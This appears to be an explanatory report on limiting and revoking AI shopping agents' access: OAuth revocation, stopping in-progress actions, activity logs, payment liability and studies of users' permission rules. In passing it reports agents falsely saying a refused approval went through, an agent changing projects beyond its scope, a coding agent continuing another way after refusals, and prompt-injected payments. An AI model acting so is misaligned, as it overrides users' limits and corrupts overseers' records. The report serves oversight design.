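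A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved certain terms and that nobody has changed them since. When an agent acts under an open mandate, the shop and the credential provider can also confirm that this agent's order stayed within the stated limits. They can't confirm that the user understood those limits, that the agent copied them correctly from the user's request, or that the merchant's description was true.

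Suppose the household's mandate allowed any cat food up to $80, and the household later complained about the $60 bag. The signed records would show that the shop and product were permitted and that the total was below the limit. That evidence could count against the household, as a confirmation could.

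## Withdrawing access and dealing with mistakes

Revoking an agent's access stops new requests, but it doesn't always stop work in progress and never undoes what the agent has already done. The household's agent may hold an OAuth grant to the mailbox, a session at the shop, a virtual card and a mandate, and the user has to end each one separately.

### Cutting off an agent

1. **Stop the task.** Cancel the current run in the agent's software, along with any schedule that would start another.
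2. **Revoke the grant at the account service.** In a Google Account, Google directs users to the linked apps page. The user chooses "Access to your Google Account", selects the agent, opens "See details" and chooses "Remove access".
3. **End its sessions.** Log out of the shop in the browser profile or remote browser that the agent used, then log out all other devices if the shop allows it. If the agent or its provider ever had the password, change it.
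4. **Cancel its means of payment.** Cancel the virtual card, withdraw any mandate through the wallet or bank that checks it, and tell the bank that the agent may no longer make payments.
5. **Look for anything it left behind.** The table below lists the likeliest places.

If unwanted orders are going through, the user should freeze the card first. A freeze takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's software.

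| What the agent may have created | Why it outlasts the agent's access | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A forwarding rule or filter | The email provider runs it | Mail settings |
| Access for another app | The other app has its own grant | The linked apps page |
| A subscription or repeat order | The shop charges the saved card | The shop account and card statements |
| A new delivery or recovery address | It is now part of the account | Address and security settings |
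| An account at another site | It has its own login | Welcome messages in the mailbox |

Replacing the card may not end a subscription, because card networks can pass the new number to merchants, so the user should also cancel the subscription with the shop. They should also delete any forwarding rule they set up to send the agent delivery messages.

Changing the user's account settings cannot delete data the agent has already copied. Google has warned that an app may keep data the user shared with it, and that the user must ask the developer to delete it.

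### Why deleting the app or changing the password may not be enough

Deleting an agent's app doesn't necessarily end its access, because the account service stores the grant. Google's developer guide *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* explains that an app can send Google a request to revoke its access when it is uninstalled. If the developer hasn't built that in, the grant remains in place. The agent provider's servers may also hold a refresh token, which lets the agent keep working without the app.

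Users can also easily remove the wrong connection. Google lists "Sign in with Google" separately from access to account data, and one app can have both, so users should check for both entries.

Changing a Google password revokes only some grants. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, the change cancels tokens for "certain products", including tokens held by apps that read the user's mail. A Gmail connector should therefore stop working, but a grant that covers only a calendar may continue. An older version of the page lists further exceptions. Programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its own products, keep their access even if they read mail. Mail connections that are already open can last until their access token expires, usually within an hour.

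Notebookcheck reports that changing a Google password signs the user out everywhere except on devices used to verify their identity, some devices running apps with account access, and linked smart home devices. It also reports that an app's access lapses after six months without use. That would eventually cut off a forgotten agent that sits idle, but not one that still checks the mailbox every week.

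Some Google products let the user set an end date when granting access, after which the refresh token expires. For the household's three-month arrangement, setting an end date would be safer than relying on someone to remember to revoke access.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way for an application to cancel its own tokens. The application sends the token to the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that application and then invalidates it. The server must support this for refresh tokens, but for access tokens support is only recommended. Cancelling a refresh token can therefore leave an access token working until it expires.

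The standard calls for immediate invalidation, but acknowledges that some servers may learn of it later than others. A longer delay arises when the token is self-contained, meaning that the service can check it without contacting the authorization server. Suppose a mail service accepts such a token for 60 minutes:

```
minute 0     the agent receives the token
minute 5     the user revokes access
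minute 60    the token expires

possible further use = 60 - 5 = 55 minutes
```

In 55 minutes, an agent could copy much of a mailbox. There are three main ways to shorten the delay:

| Method | Delay after revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Up to the token's remaining life | More renewals |
| A live check on every request | Almost none, unless the service stores earlier answers | An extra query each time, and a dependence on the authorization server |
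| Shared revocation signals | The time it takes to deliver and act on a message | Each service must subscribe and build a response |

Shortening a token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes cuts the longest delay before a revocation takes effect by the same amount. An agent working around the clock would then need 288 renewals a day instead of 24, but one that works for a few minutes a week would need few extra renewals. Revocation takes effect even faster if the service checks each request with the authorization server, but when that server is down, the service must either refuse every request or accept some from agents whose access the user has revoked.

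Google's Cross-Account Protection, an example of shared signals, notifies subscribed apps when Google has revoked a token or ended a user's sessions. If the household signs in to the shop with Google, the shop could respond by ending the agent's session there. Google leaves the response to each app, so the signal alone doesn't guarantee that the session will end.

A service can combine these methods. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the choice to each provider, based on its assessment of its risks. A provider could sensibly use short-lived tokens for reading delivery notices and a live check for placing orders, where one request made after access is withdrawn can cost money.

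### Actions already under way

Even a perfectly enforced revocation may come too late to stop an action the agent has already started. The protocols that connect agents to services offer little guarantee that such an action will stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several of them. Under the Model Context Protocol, a service that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel a task and has no command to cancel all tasks at once.

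Software on the agent's side has similar problems. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The test programs used no language model. Each simulated action wrote an entry to a log, which showed whether the action took effect before or after the stop.

In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the action ran on a separate thread. Three of those five stopped cleanly when the action was one that Python can interrupt. In the JavaScript framework, this also happened without a separate thread.

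Approval prompts had a related fault. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, and in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. For example, an agent could email the courier about an order while still waiting for the user to approve it. When Khan ran real models on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written the tasks to make the problem possible. On a more natural customer-service benchmark, the models made changes one at a time.

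Resuming a paused task can also cause harm by repeating an action. Both versions of LangGraph reran the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action taken in that step before the pause happened twice. A household should check whether the shop already has a stopped order before resuming it.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Once the user cancels a run, SoundGate blocks the run's remaining actions. It blocked every violation measured in the study and added about a millisecond to each change. It can't stop an action that reaches the shop by another path.

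### When authority has fully stopped

Suppose two adults have each authorised the same shopping agent, and the first withdraws permission. The agent's software confirms the cancellation, the authorization server revokes the token, and the program on the first adult's computer exits. But the agent has already reserved a delivery slot and queued a message, and another program can still turn the reservation and message into an order.

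Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define when a withdrawn grant has fully stopped. No covered service may accept a new action that relies on it, and there must be a record of every relevant action that a service accepted before blocking the grant. Their method has five steps:

1. **Cut.** A central ledger retires the grant, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
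2. **Fence.** Each service that could carry out an action starts rejecting any that rely on the retired grant, including actions the agent prepared earlier.
3. **Account for what remains.** Each service reports its unfinished tasks, queued messages and reservations. Every message sent from one service to another must match exactly one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.
4. **Preserve independent work.** A task can continue under the second adult's grant if that grant is sufficient by itself. The system must explicitly switch the task to that grant, without changing or widening what it does.
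5. **Decide.** The result is "quiescent" (fully stopped), "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A timeout never counts as proof that the work has stopped.

The third step catches orders in transit between services, which separate checks would miss. One service can correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends an order, and another can correctly report an empty incoming queue just before that order arrives.

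Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 scripted cases on a local system. In each of the main comparisons, an action was already scheduled when the user tried to stop it:

| What the system did | Late actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged a cancellation | 2 of 2 |
| Cut the grant without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cut the grant and fenced the service | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked after a restart, and against a program that still had an out-of-date copy of the permissions. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The tests show that the fence, not the cancellation or the cut, stops late actions. They don't show how well the method would work at a real shop or email provider, because none took part.

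A service gets an "indeterminate" result if it offers no way to block further actions or inspect its unfinished work, because a job that has stopped can look the same from outside as one that will act tomorrow. Consumers can't expect proof that a job has stopped until their services build these controls. In the meantime, freezing a card blocks new payments, although the shop may still collect a charge that the bank approved before the freeze.

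### Withdrawing one link in a chain

Agents can pass authority to other agents, so the user may want to withdraw one connection without breaking others. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access. Suppose the household's shopping agent and its meal-planning agent both use a price-comparison agent, which in turn uses a coupon agent. The rule is:

```
agents to cut off = agents with authority before the change
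                    minus agents that still have it afterwards
```

If the user withdraws only the shopping agent's link, no other agent loses access, because the price agent still has authority from the meal planner. A system that cut off everything below the link would disable the price and coupon agents unnecessarily. If the meal planner had no link to the price agent, the price and coupon agents should both lose access, even if another company runs the coupon agent. A system that checks only one company's agents could miss the coupon agent.

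Withdrawing both links at once can cause another error. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the price agent still has the other link, and leaves the agent running with no valid authority. The software has to remove both links before checking which agents still have authority.

Liu and colleagues checked the rule on 500 recorded LangGraph runs, and it gave the correct result every time. In 320 cases, it preserved a shared agent that cutting everything below would have disabled. The runs repeated 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, so they were much less varied than runs of 500 different combinations would have been.

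The rule requires only one valid authorisation, so it wouldn't suit a household where both adults must agree. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation to the services or deal with actions already in progress.

### What an activity log must record

After a mistake, the user needs to know which actions were the agent's. A log of their shared session can't show this, and the agent's own report isn't reliable enough either, since agents in Hossen's tests sometimes said that a refused approval had gone through.

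The account service should therefore write the log, and the agent should have its own credential so that the service can recognise it. An entry for the weekly order could look like this:

```json
{
  "sequence": 90417,
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:14:22Z",
  "account": "account_holder_4821",
  "actor": "shopping_agent",
  "grant": "household_order_3",
  "action": "place_order",
  "details": {"order": "A-1093", "total": "80.00 USD",
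              "address": "home"},
  "approved_by": "standing rule, 2026-11-20",
  "result": "accepted"
}
```

The `grant` field connects the action to the permission that the user would revoke. The `approved_by` field shows whether the user confirmed this order, allowed it in advance through a standing rule, or did neither. If one agent passed the work to another, the entry should name both. When an agent changes a setting, the log should keep the old value so that the user can restore it. The log should also include refused requests, since these may be the first sign of an attack.

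The log also has to record when the service blocked the agent, in the same numbered sequence as the agent's actions. Zhu and Wang use each service's own order of events because clocks and records at different companies may not match. The order can affect who loses money, since the bank may have to cover a payment made after the user withdrew permission.

### Who pays for a wrong payment in the United States

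US law treats debit and credit cards differently. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and most electronic payments from a bank account, protects consumers from transfers that another person makes without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. If the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, this protection does not apply until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the act, the consumer is fully liable if such a person exceeds the authority they were given.

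If the same rule applies to agents, the household would have to pay for an $800 order even though it told the agent to spend no more than $80. It would remain liable until it notified the bank. Removing the agent from a Google Account or a shop doesn't count as notice to the bank, so the fourth step above includes notifying the bank.

The consumer has more protection if a thief steals the card or login. They are liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, but liability can reach $500 if they wait longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, they may be liable for all later losses that a prompt report would have prevented.

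The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use isn't unauthorised if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate with permission to spend up to $500. The associate spent about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder responsible. By analogy, a user may be liable for an AI agent's charges even if the agent made them against the user's private instructions.

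Cardholders can also dispute a credit card charge if the shop didn't deliver the goods as agreed. This right doesn't cover an agent's mistake if the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The household then depends on the shop's returns policy.

### Who pays in the European Union

Under the PSD2 directive, whether the user gets a refund depends mainly on whether they authorised the payment. If they didn't, the payment provider must normally refund it by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The user may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card or login. They bear the whole loss if they deliberately, or through gross negligence, failed to protect their credentials. To get a refund, they must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

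If the user disputes a payment, the provider has to prove that it authenticated the payment properly. Its record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the user authorised the payment. A signed mandate could give the provider stronger evidence.

PSD2 also allows refunds for some authorised payments that the shop initiates, such as card payments. The user qualifies if they did not approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. They have eight weeks to claim. This might help if an agent places an unusually large order under an open mandate, but if the mandate set a maximum of €80, the user would have a weaker complaint about an €80 charge.

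For an ordinary wrong purchase, consumer law may be more useful than payment law. EU consumers can return many online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Exceptions include food that spoils quickly.

### What the law leaves unsettled

These rules date from before consumer AI agents, and several questions remain open:

- **Is the agent another person or the user's tool?** The US statutes refer to a "person" who acts with or without authority. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one gaining access. That case was about hacking law, but if courts applied the same reasoning to payments, a mistaken order could count as the user's own.
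- **Does a limited grant count as handing over access?** The US rule on shared access fits a lent debit card. It fits less well when the user has approved a token for one shop and $80, and the agent gets round that limit.
- **Is a payment authorised if planted text misled the agent?** Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. In a prompt injection attack, the thief may never obtain it, because the agent makes the payment with access the user gave it.
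- **Is it grossly negligent to give an agent a bank login?** An EU provider could argue that it is, especially if its terms forbid sharing the login. A user who connected the agent through a route the bank offers would have a stronger defence.
- **Can the user recover the loss from the agent's provider?** Payment law mainly divides losses between the user and the payment provider. A claim against the company behind the agent would depend on its contract with the user and on general consumer and liability law.

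## Whether consumers set limits and keep to them

An $80 cap protects a household only if someone sets it. Protection also depends on whether the limits people choose stop unwanted actions, and whether people later review or withdraw the access they have given. Opinion polls mostly measure whether people want limits. An experiment from August 2026 recorded which rules people chose and what those rules stopped. The best evidence on reviewing and withdrawing access comes from phones and Google accounts, and is older than today's consumer agents.

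### What people tell pollsters

Most people say they don't want an agent to buy things unsupervised. On April 7, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would let an AI shopping agent spend without their final approval. Of those, 56% wouldn't let one shop for them at all, 24% would want to approve every transaction, and 10% would allow purchases above $25 without approval. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January. At most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies, while 31% would let it narrow down the choice of household supplies.

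People who expect to use shopping agents are also cautious. In an undated survey of 1,000 Americans by YouGov and Visa, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI buy things for them. Of those, 81% wouldn't be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorization, and 48% wouldn't allow more than $25. Two-thirds said they would use a safeguard that sent purchases above a set amount to a person for review.

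Support for spending limits depends on how the question is worded. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned, covers 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. When asked what would make them comfortable with an autonomous agent, 37% chose approval before any purchase, 33% an on/off control and 28% the ability to set spending limits. About a quarter said no condition would make them comfortable. The report also gives 36% as the share of consumers capping an agent's spending at a set amount.

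Some people may also doubt that an agent would respect a limit. YouGov surveyed 2,080 British adults in June 2026 for ACI Worldwide's *Six in Ten UK Consumers Would Stop Using an AI Shopping Agent*. Only 43% trusted AI to follow spending limits, and 69% didn't trust it even when it followed rules they had set. Consumers don't need to trust the agent to follow a limit if their card issuer enforces it. ACI sells payment technology and uses the results to argue for "hard spending limits", so it has an interest in these findings.

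A survey by the marketing agency Croud appears to contradict the others. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), 69% of the Americans surveyed would let AI buy something without approving the specific purchase. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 61% of consumers would let an agent buy for them with the right safeguards and benefits, but only 22% chose the most popular single condition, a 24-hour cancellation window. This suggests how Croud's figure could be so high. Someone who would let an agent buy one hard-to-find item can count as open to automatic purchases without wanting an agent to do the weekly shopping.

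Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked about particular purchases rather than agents in general. Fifteen people each played a shopper with a given history. They saw the product information, price, return policy and availability, then chose the most the agent was allowed to do: not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. "Confirm first" was the most common choice across 1,110 answers. The participants weren't spending their own money, and two of them were co-authors, though excluding those two didn't change the main results.

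These answers are all hypothetical, but they consistently indicate that people want an agent to ask before it buys. Asking first leaves the decision to whoever answers the prompt, so it isn't the same as a limit.

### Whether people set limits when they can

Consumers can now set some of the limits that pollsters ask about. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that Mastercard introduced a virtual card for agents on September 17. Cardholders can cap spending, restrict where the agent shops or require approval before checkout. Sataua doesn't report how many cardholders set these limits. Mastercard and the banks that issue the cards could presumably count them, and those counts would be better evidence than another opinion poll.

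Mastercard expects habits to change, and its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues that people have to gain confidence in agents by using them (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026). On that view, people would start with tight limits and loosen them after several correct orders. YouGov's April survey offers slight support. Among people who had used AI to find recipes, 34% ruled out agent shopping, compared with 56% of all respondents, and 22% would allow purchases above $25. But people who are keen on AI may be more likely both to use it for recipes and to accept agent shopping.

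There is more evidence on people who work with software, although they aren't typical consumers. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, published in October 2026, 50.5% of 107 practitioners said they constrain agents in advance, for example through settings. One interviewee described marking some directories and commands as off limits. But 40.2% said they let an agent run with little active monitoring, and 56.1% wanted finer controls than they had.

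These respondents know how to edit a settings file, volunteered for a survey about AI agents, and were describing their own behaviour. In Anthropic's usage figures for Claude Code, many sessions ran with permission checks off.

### An experiment with standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) recorded what participants did as well as what they said. Yan recruited US residents through a research platform on August 4 and 5, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 people, who each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

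Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through one scripted day. It sorted the inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan compared three designs:

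- **Approving each action (34 people).** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** Claude Sonnet 5 had judged every action before the study. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the participant chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five necessary actions outside these categories, such as looking up travel times, ran automatically.

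People who used the standing rules blocked the least overreach, 39.6%, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 59.6% among people who approved each action. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

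The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The 245 overreach actions in this group (seven for each person) ended as follows:

```
Rule       Actions    What happened
ask          199      133 approved, 66 denied
allow         15      15 ran automatically
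never         31      31 blocked automatically

Ran:      133 + 15 = 148
Blocked:   66 + 31 =  97
```

So the user had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The group also approved each of the seven more often than the other two groups did:

| Overreach action | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
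| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column overstates the difference somewhat because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt, so the count left out those most opposed to an action. But of all overreach actions, prompted or not, 60% ran under the standing rules, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups, so the missing refusals can't explain the whole gap.

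The people who approved each action saw the most prompts and were the least likely to accept overreach, so approval fatigue doesn't explain the difference either. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risky part, but Yan didn't collect participants' reasons.

Participants might still have welcomed some of the overreach. Nearly everyone accepted the call to the airport, for example. Leaving out that call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their order.

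Some approvals contradicted what participants had said earlier. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples in each category. The standing-rules group later received 56 prompts for kinds of overreach they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. Nearly half the group approved at least one. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or paid less attention once the day was under way.

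The rule on private information was the clearest missed opportunity. Choosing "never" would have blocked both attempts to read private data without blocking any necessary action. Ten people chose it, 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". As a result, 36 of the 70 attempts succeeded. Participants didn't know what would happen that day, so it was reasonable to keep their options open when they wrote the rules. A household that connects an agent to its mailbox faces much the same uncertainty.

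People with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They spent 129 seconds on their rules and decisions, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved each action, but this difference could be due to chance. The time saved might grow over months of use, since people only have to set up the rules once.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs. Someone whose rules protect them poorly may therefore have no sense that anything is wrong.

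### How much the experiment can establish

Nobody's money or messages were at stake. A $25 lounge pass is easier to approve when there is no real charge, so the approval rates may be too high. This applies to all three groups, so it casts less doubt on the comparison between them.

Assignment was only partly random, because Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group to even out the numbers. Among the 94 usable participants from the first stage, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 points between standing rules and approving each action and 19.0 between standing rules and automated review. Only 16 of the 94 had standing rules, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the later recruits evidently didn't cause the gaps.

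Yan applied a stricter test to six of the comparisons together, because a study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. The gap between standing rules and approving each action remained statistically reliable (adjusted p = 0.009), but the gap between standing rules and automated review did not (p = 0.068).

The designs differed in several ways at once, including how many prompts people saw and when they made decisions, so the study can't show that writing rules makes people careless. Yan registered the outcomes, exclusions and types of analysis in advance, which leaves less room for choosing a method afterwards because it gives flattering results. But Yan is the sole author, and another team should repeat the study before product designers rely on it.

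The rules were very broad. Participants couldn't write "up to $80 at Corner Pantry" or "only messages from this shop", which are the limits the household needs. An $80 cap alone would have let through the insurance and the lounge pass.

Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises which actions it covers. The experiment avoided this problem by fixing every category in advance, so Yan tested recognition separately. Three people labelled 120 software tools by what they do, and Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the same tools from their descriptions. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model got the main action right 90% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. Yan concludes that this kind of labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security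 boundary on its own.

A firm rule can also block useful work, or allow more than the user meant. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped 11 necessary actions as well as 31 cases of overreach. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one person gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another person refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. That person couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

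### Earlier evidence from phone permissions

People have been granting permissions to phone apps for much longer than to agents. At first, Android listed all the permissions an app requested before the user installed it, much as a connector's consent screen does now. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Most survey respondents claimed to have turned down an app over its permissions at least once, but only a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe doing so.

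These rates are old, and the screens used technical terms. The rates are most relevant when someone connecting an agent to a mailbox wants to get past the consent screen. They are less relevant to a spending cap, since most people understand "$80" without help.

Later versions of Android asked for a permission when the app needed it. In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks, who accepted 84% of requests. As with coding agents' prompts, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. The comparison with agents is also loose, because a phone permission usually gives access to one thing, such as the camera, while an agent with access to a shop account can take many different actions.

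Many people leave permissions in place after granting them. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of the phone users who took part had never removed one. They saw no reason to, didn't know how, or hadn't thought of it. A permission given to an agent is just as easy to forget, and it can do more harm if the agent keeps working.

### Do people review what they have connected?

The closest precedent for an agent's connector is an app connected to a Google Account, which gets its access in the same way. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*. In a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that listed the apps connected to their accounts, so the researchers could compare what people remembered with the actual list.

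Two-thirds of the 214 had at least one connected app with access beyond simple sign-in. Among these 143 people:

- 56% rarely reviewed such access, and 24% never did;
- 33% couldn't remember authorizing at least one of the apps they were shown;
- 49% hadn't known that at least one of those apps could reach their account data;
- 43% wanted to remove at least one of them.

Participants often forgot that they had connected an app. In the first survey, some said they hadn't connected one or weren't sure. Of the 95 of them who returned for the second survey, 52 had one. Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it still had access to their account. Others didn't worry because they assumed Google had vetted the apps. One said, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google."

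The odds that a participant wanted to keep an app were about six times higher if they had used it in the past month. A household would therefore be unlikely to remove an agent that places an order every week, even if the agent had more access than it needed. People are more likely to forget the access they gave an agent they tried once and abandoned.

These figures probably apply well to an agent's access to a mailbox, but many of the apps in the Google study were games, and an agent that sends messages or spends money gives its user more reminders that it has access. The sample was also young, and participants may have overstated how often they check.

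People may also behave differently when money is involved. Open banking lets people connect apps to their bank accounts and later disconnect them, and gambling sites let customers cap their own deposits. Both resemble an agent's spending limit more than a phone permission does. If people take more care over money than over data, the phone and Google figures are a better guide to how the household will manage access to its mailbox than to how it will manage its $80 cap.

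### The case that people will set limits

Yan's participants had to give a single answer covering every kind of spending, from an airport ride to an unwanted lounge pass, and few sensible people would answer "always" or "never". The household has a much easier decision because it knows what it usually spends at the shop, and if it sets the cap too low, one order is refused.

Older systems often lacked the control that people wanted. In the Google study, 52% of people with connected apps wanted to change which data at least one app could reach, but the settings page only let them remove the app. When asked about possible new features, 89% of all 214 participants wanted to mark particular data, such as certain emails, as off limits to apps. People who don't use a control that offers only full access or none might still use a more precise one.

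A reminder may also get people's attention. After looking at the settings page for one minute, about half the participants in the Google study said they would change something. A majority wanted a monthly reminder to review their apps, and another 37% wanted a yearly one. Most would also accept having to reapprove each app at least once a year. An expiry date on the agent's access would protect people who ignore the reminder.

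Yan suggests several untested improvements to the rules. Before someone chooses "ask", the screen could show examples of the prompts that would follow. After several approvals for the same recipient, the software could propose a rule covering only that recipient, which the user would have to confirm. For reversible actions, a short countdown with a cancel button could replace the prompt. These changes would bring people closer to a firm decision without making them predict everything.

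### The case that they won't

The favourable figures mostly measure what people intend to do. In the Google study, over 70% said they planned to review their connected apps in six months, but 80% of those with apps had rarely or never done so before. Similarly, in the Android study, fewer people could describe refusing an app than claimed to have done it. Surveys about agents can easily contain the same exaggeration.

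Yan's experiment also gave people better conditions for setting rules than they would have at home. The screen explained the choices, nothing was preselected, and participants couldn't start the day until they had chosen. Most still chose to put the decision off. When a prompt arrived later, they often approved an action they had said they would never want. A more detailed form wouldn't help someone who prefers not to decide in advance.

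Setting a limit takes effort up front, and sooner or later it will block an order the household wanted. It helps only if the agent makes a mistake or someone misleads the agent, which the household may never see happen. After a blocked order, the easiest response is to raise the limit, and people who already feel in control have little reason to lower it again.

Polls of the whole population are a poor guide to how agents' users will behave, because the most cautious people may not use agents at all. If the 56% in YouGov's survey who would refuse to let an agent shop for them stay away, the people who do use one will be more trusting than average. Some of them may still set a spending cap, since many likely users said they wanted safeguards.

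The pessimistic case is stronger for access to private data, because the experiment and the Google study both found that people leave access open when they could close it. There is too little evidence to say which case is stronger for a dollar cap on a repeated purchase. A card issuer could find out by requiring half of its new agent-card customers to enter a cap and making it optional for the rest. After six months, it could measure how many customers in each group still had a cap, how many had raised it and how much unwanted spending the caps had stopped.

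## Setting limits on the user's behalf

If users set no limits or set them too loosely, the product can set limits for them. It can start with safe defaults, work out limits from the user's request, predict what the user would allow, or have a second AI model review each action.

| Approach | Who decides | What the user sees | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | The product's designers, in advance | A limit already in place, which the user can usually change | An ordinary order fails, or an unwanted one turns up on the card statement |
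| Limits derived from the task | Software, from the user's request | Sometimes a list of limits to approve | The agent can't finish, or does something the request never ruled out |
| Predicted permissions | A model that has learned from past choices | Nothing, or a prompt when the model is unsure | A wrong refusal stalls the task, but a wrong grant may go unnoticed |
| Automated review | A second model, at each action | Usually nothing | A wrong block sends the agent another way, and a miss shows only in its effects |

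### Safe defaults

A default works best where nearly everyone wants the same thing. Hardly any household wants a grocery agent to change a password, buy gift cards or send orders to a new address, so a product can block all three from the start. It can also end the agent's access after 90 days unless the user renews it. A default spending cap is harder to choose, because $80 suits this household but a family of six may need $300. The product could instead require the user to enter a cap before the agent places any orders.

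Users can undo defaults they find inconvenient. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some system commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules allow practically any command. Claude Code now ignores the broadest rules while its automated review mode is on. Consumers, who see fewer prompts, may have less reason to loosen their settings.

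### Limits derived from the request

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on the task. Bagdasaryan (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gives the example of deleting email, which may be right or wrong depending on what the email contains and why the user wants it gone. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, propose that giving an agent a task should authorise only the operations the task implies, such as sending $100 to Bob, and not bank transfers in general. MiniScope and ceLLMate also base permissions on the task.

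Suppose the household writes: "Every week, order dish soap, coffee filters and cat food from Corner Pantry for up to $80, and check my email to see what has arrived." Software could derive the following limits from that sentence alone:

| Limit | What the request settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Corner Pantry | Whether other sellers on its site count |
| Goods | Three kinds of product | Brands, sizes, quantities and substitutes |
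| Amount | $80 an order | Whether that includes delivery and tax |
| Frequency | One order a week | Whether to skip a week when nothing has run out |
| Payment | Nothing | Which card, and whether store credit is allowed |
| Delivery | Nothing | Which of the saved addresses |
| Mailbox | Reading messages about deliveries | Which senders to believe |
| End date | Nothing | When the arrangement stops |

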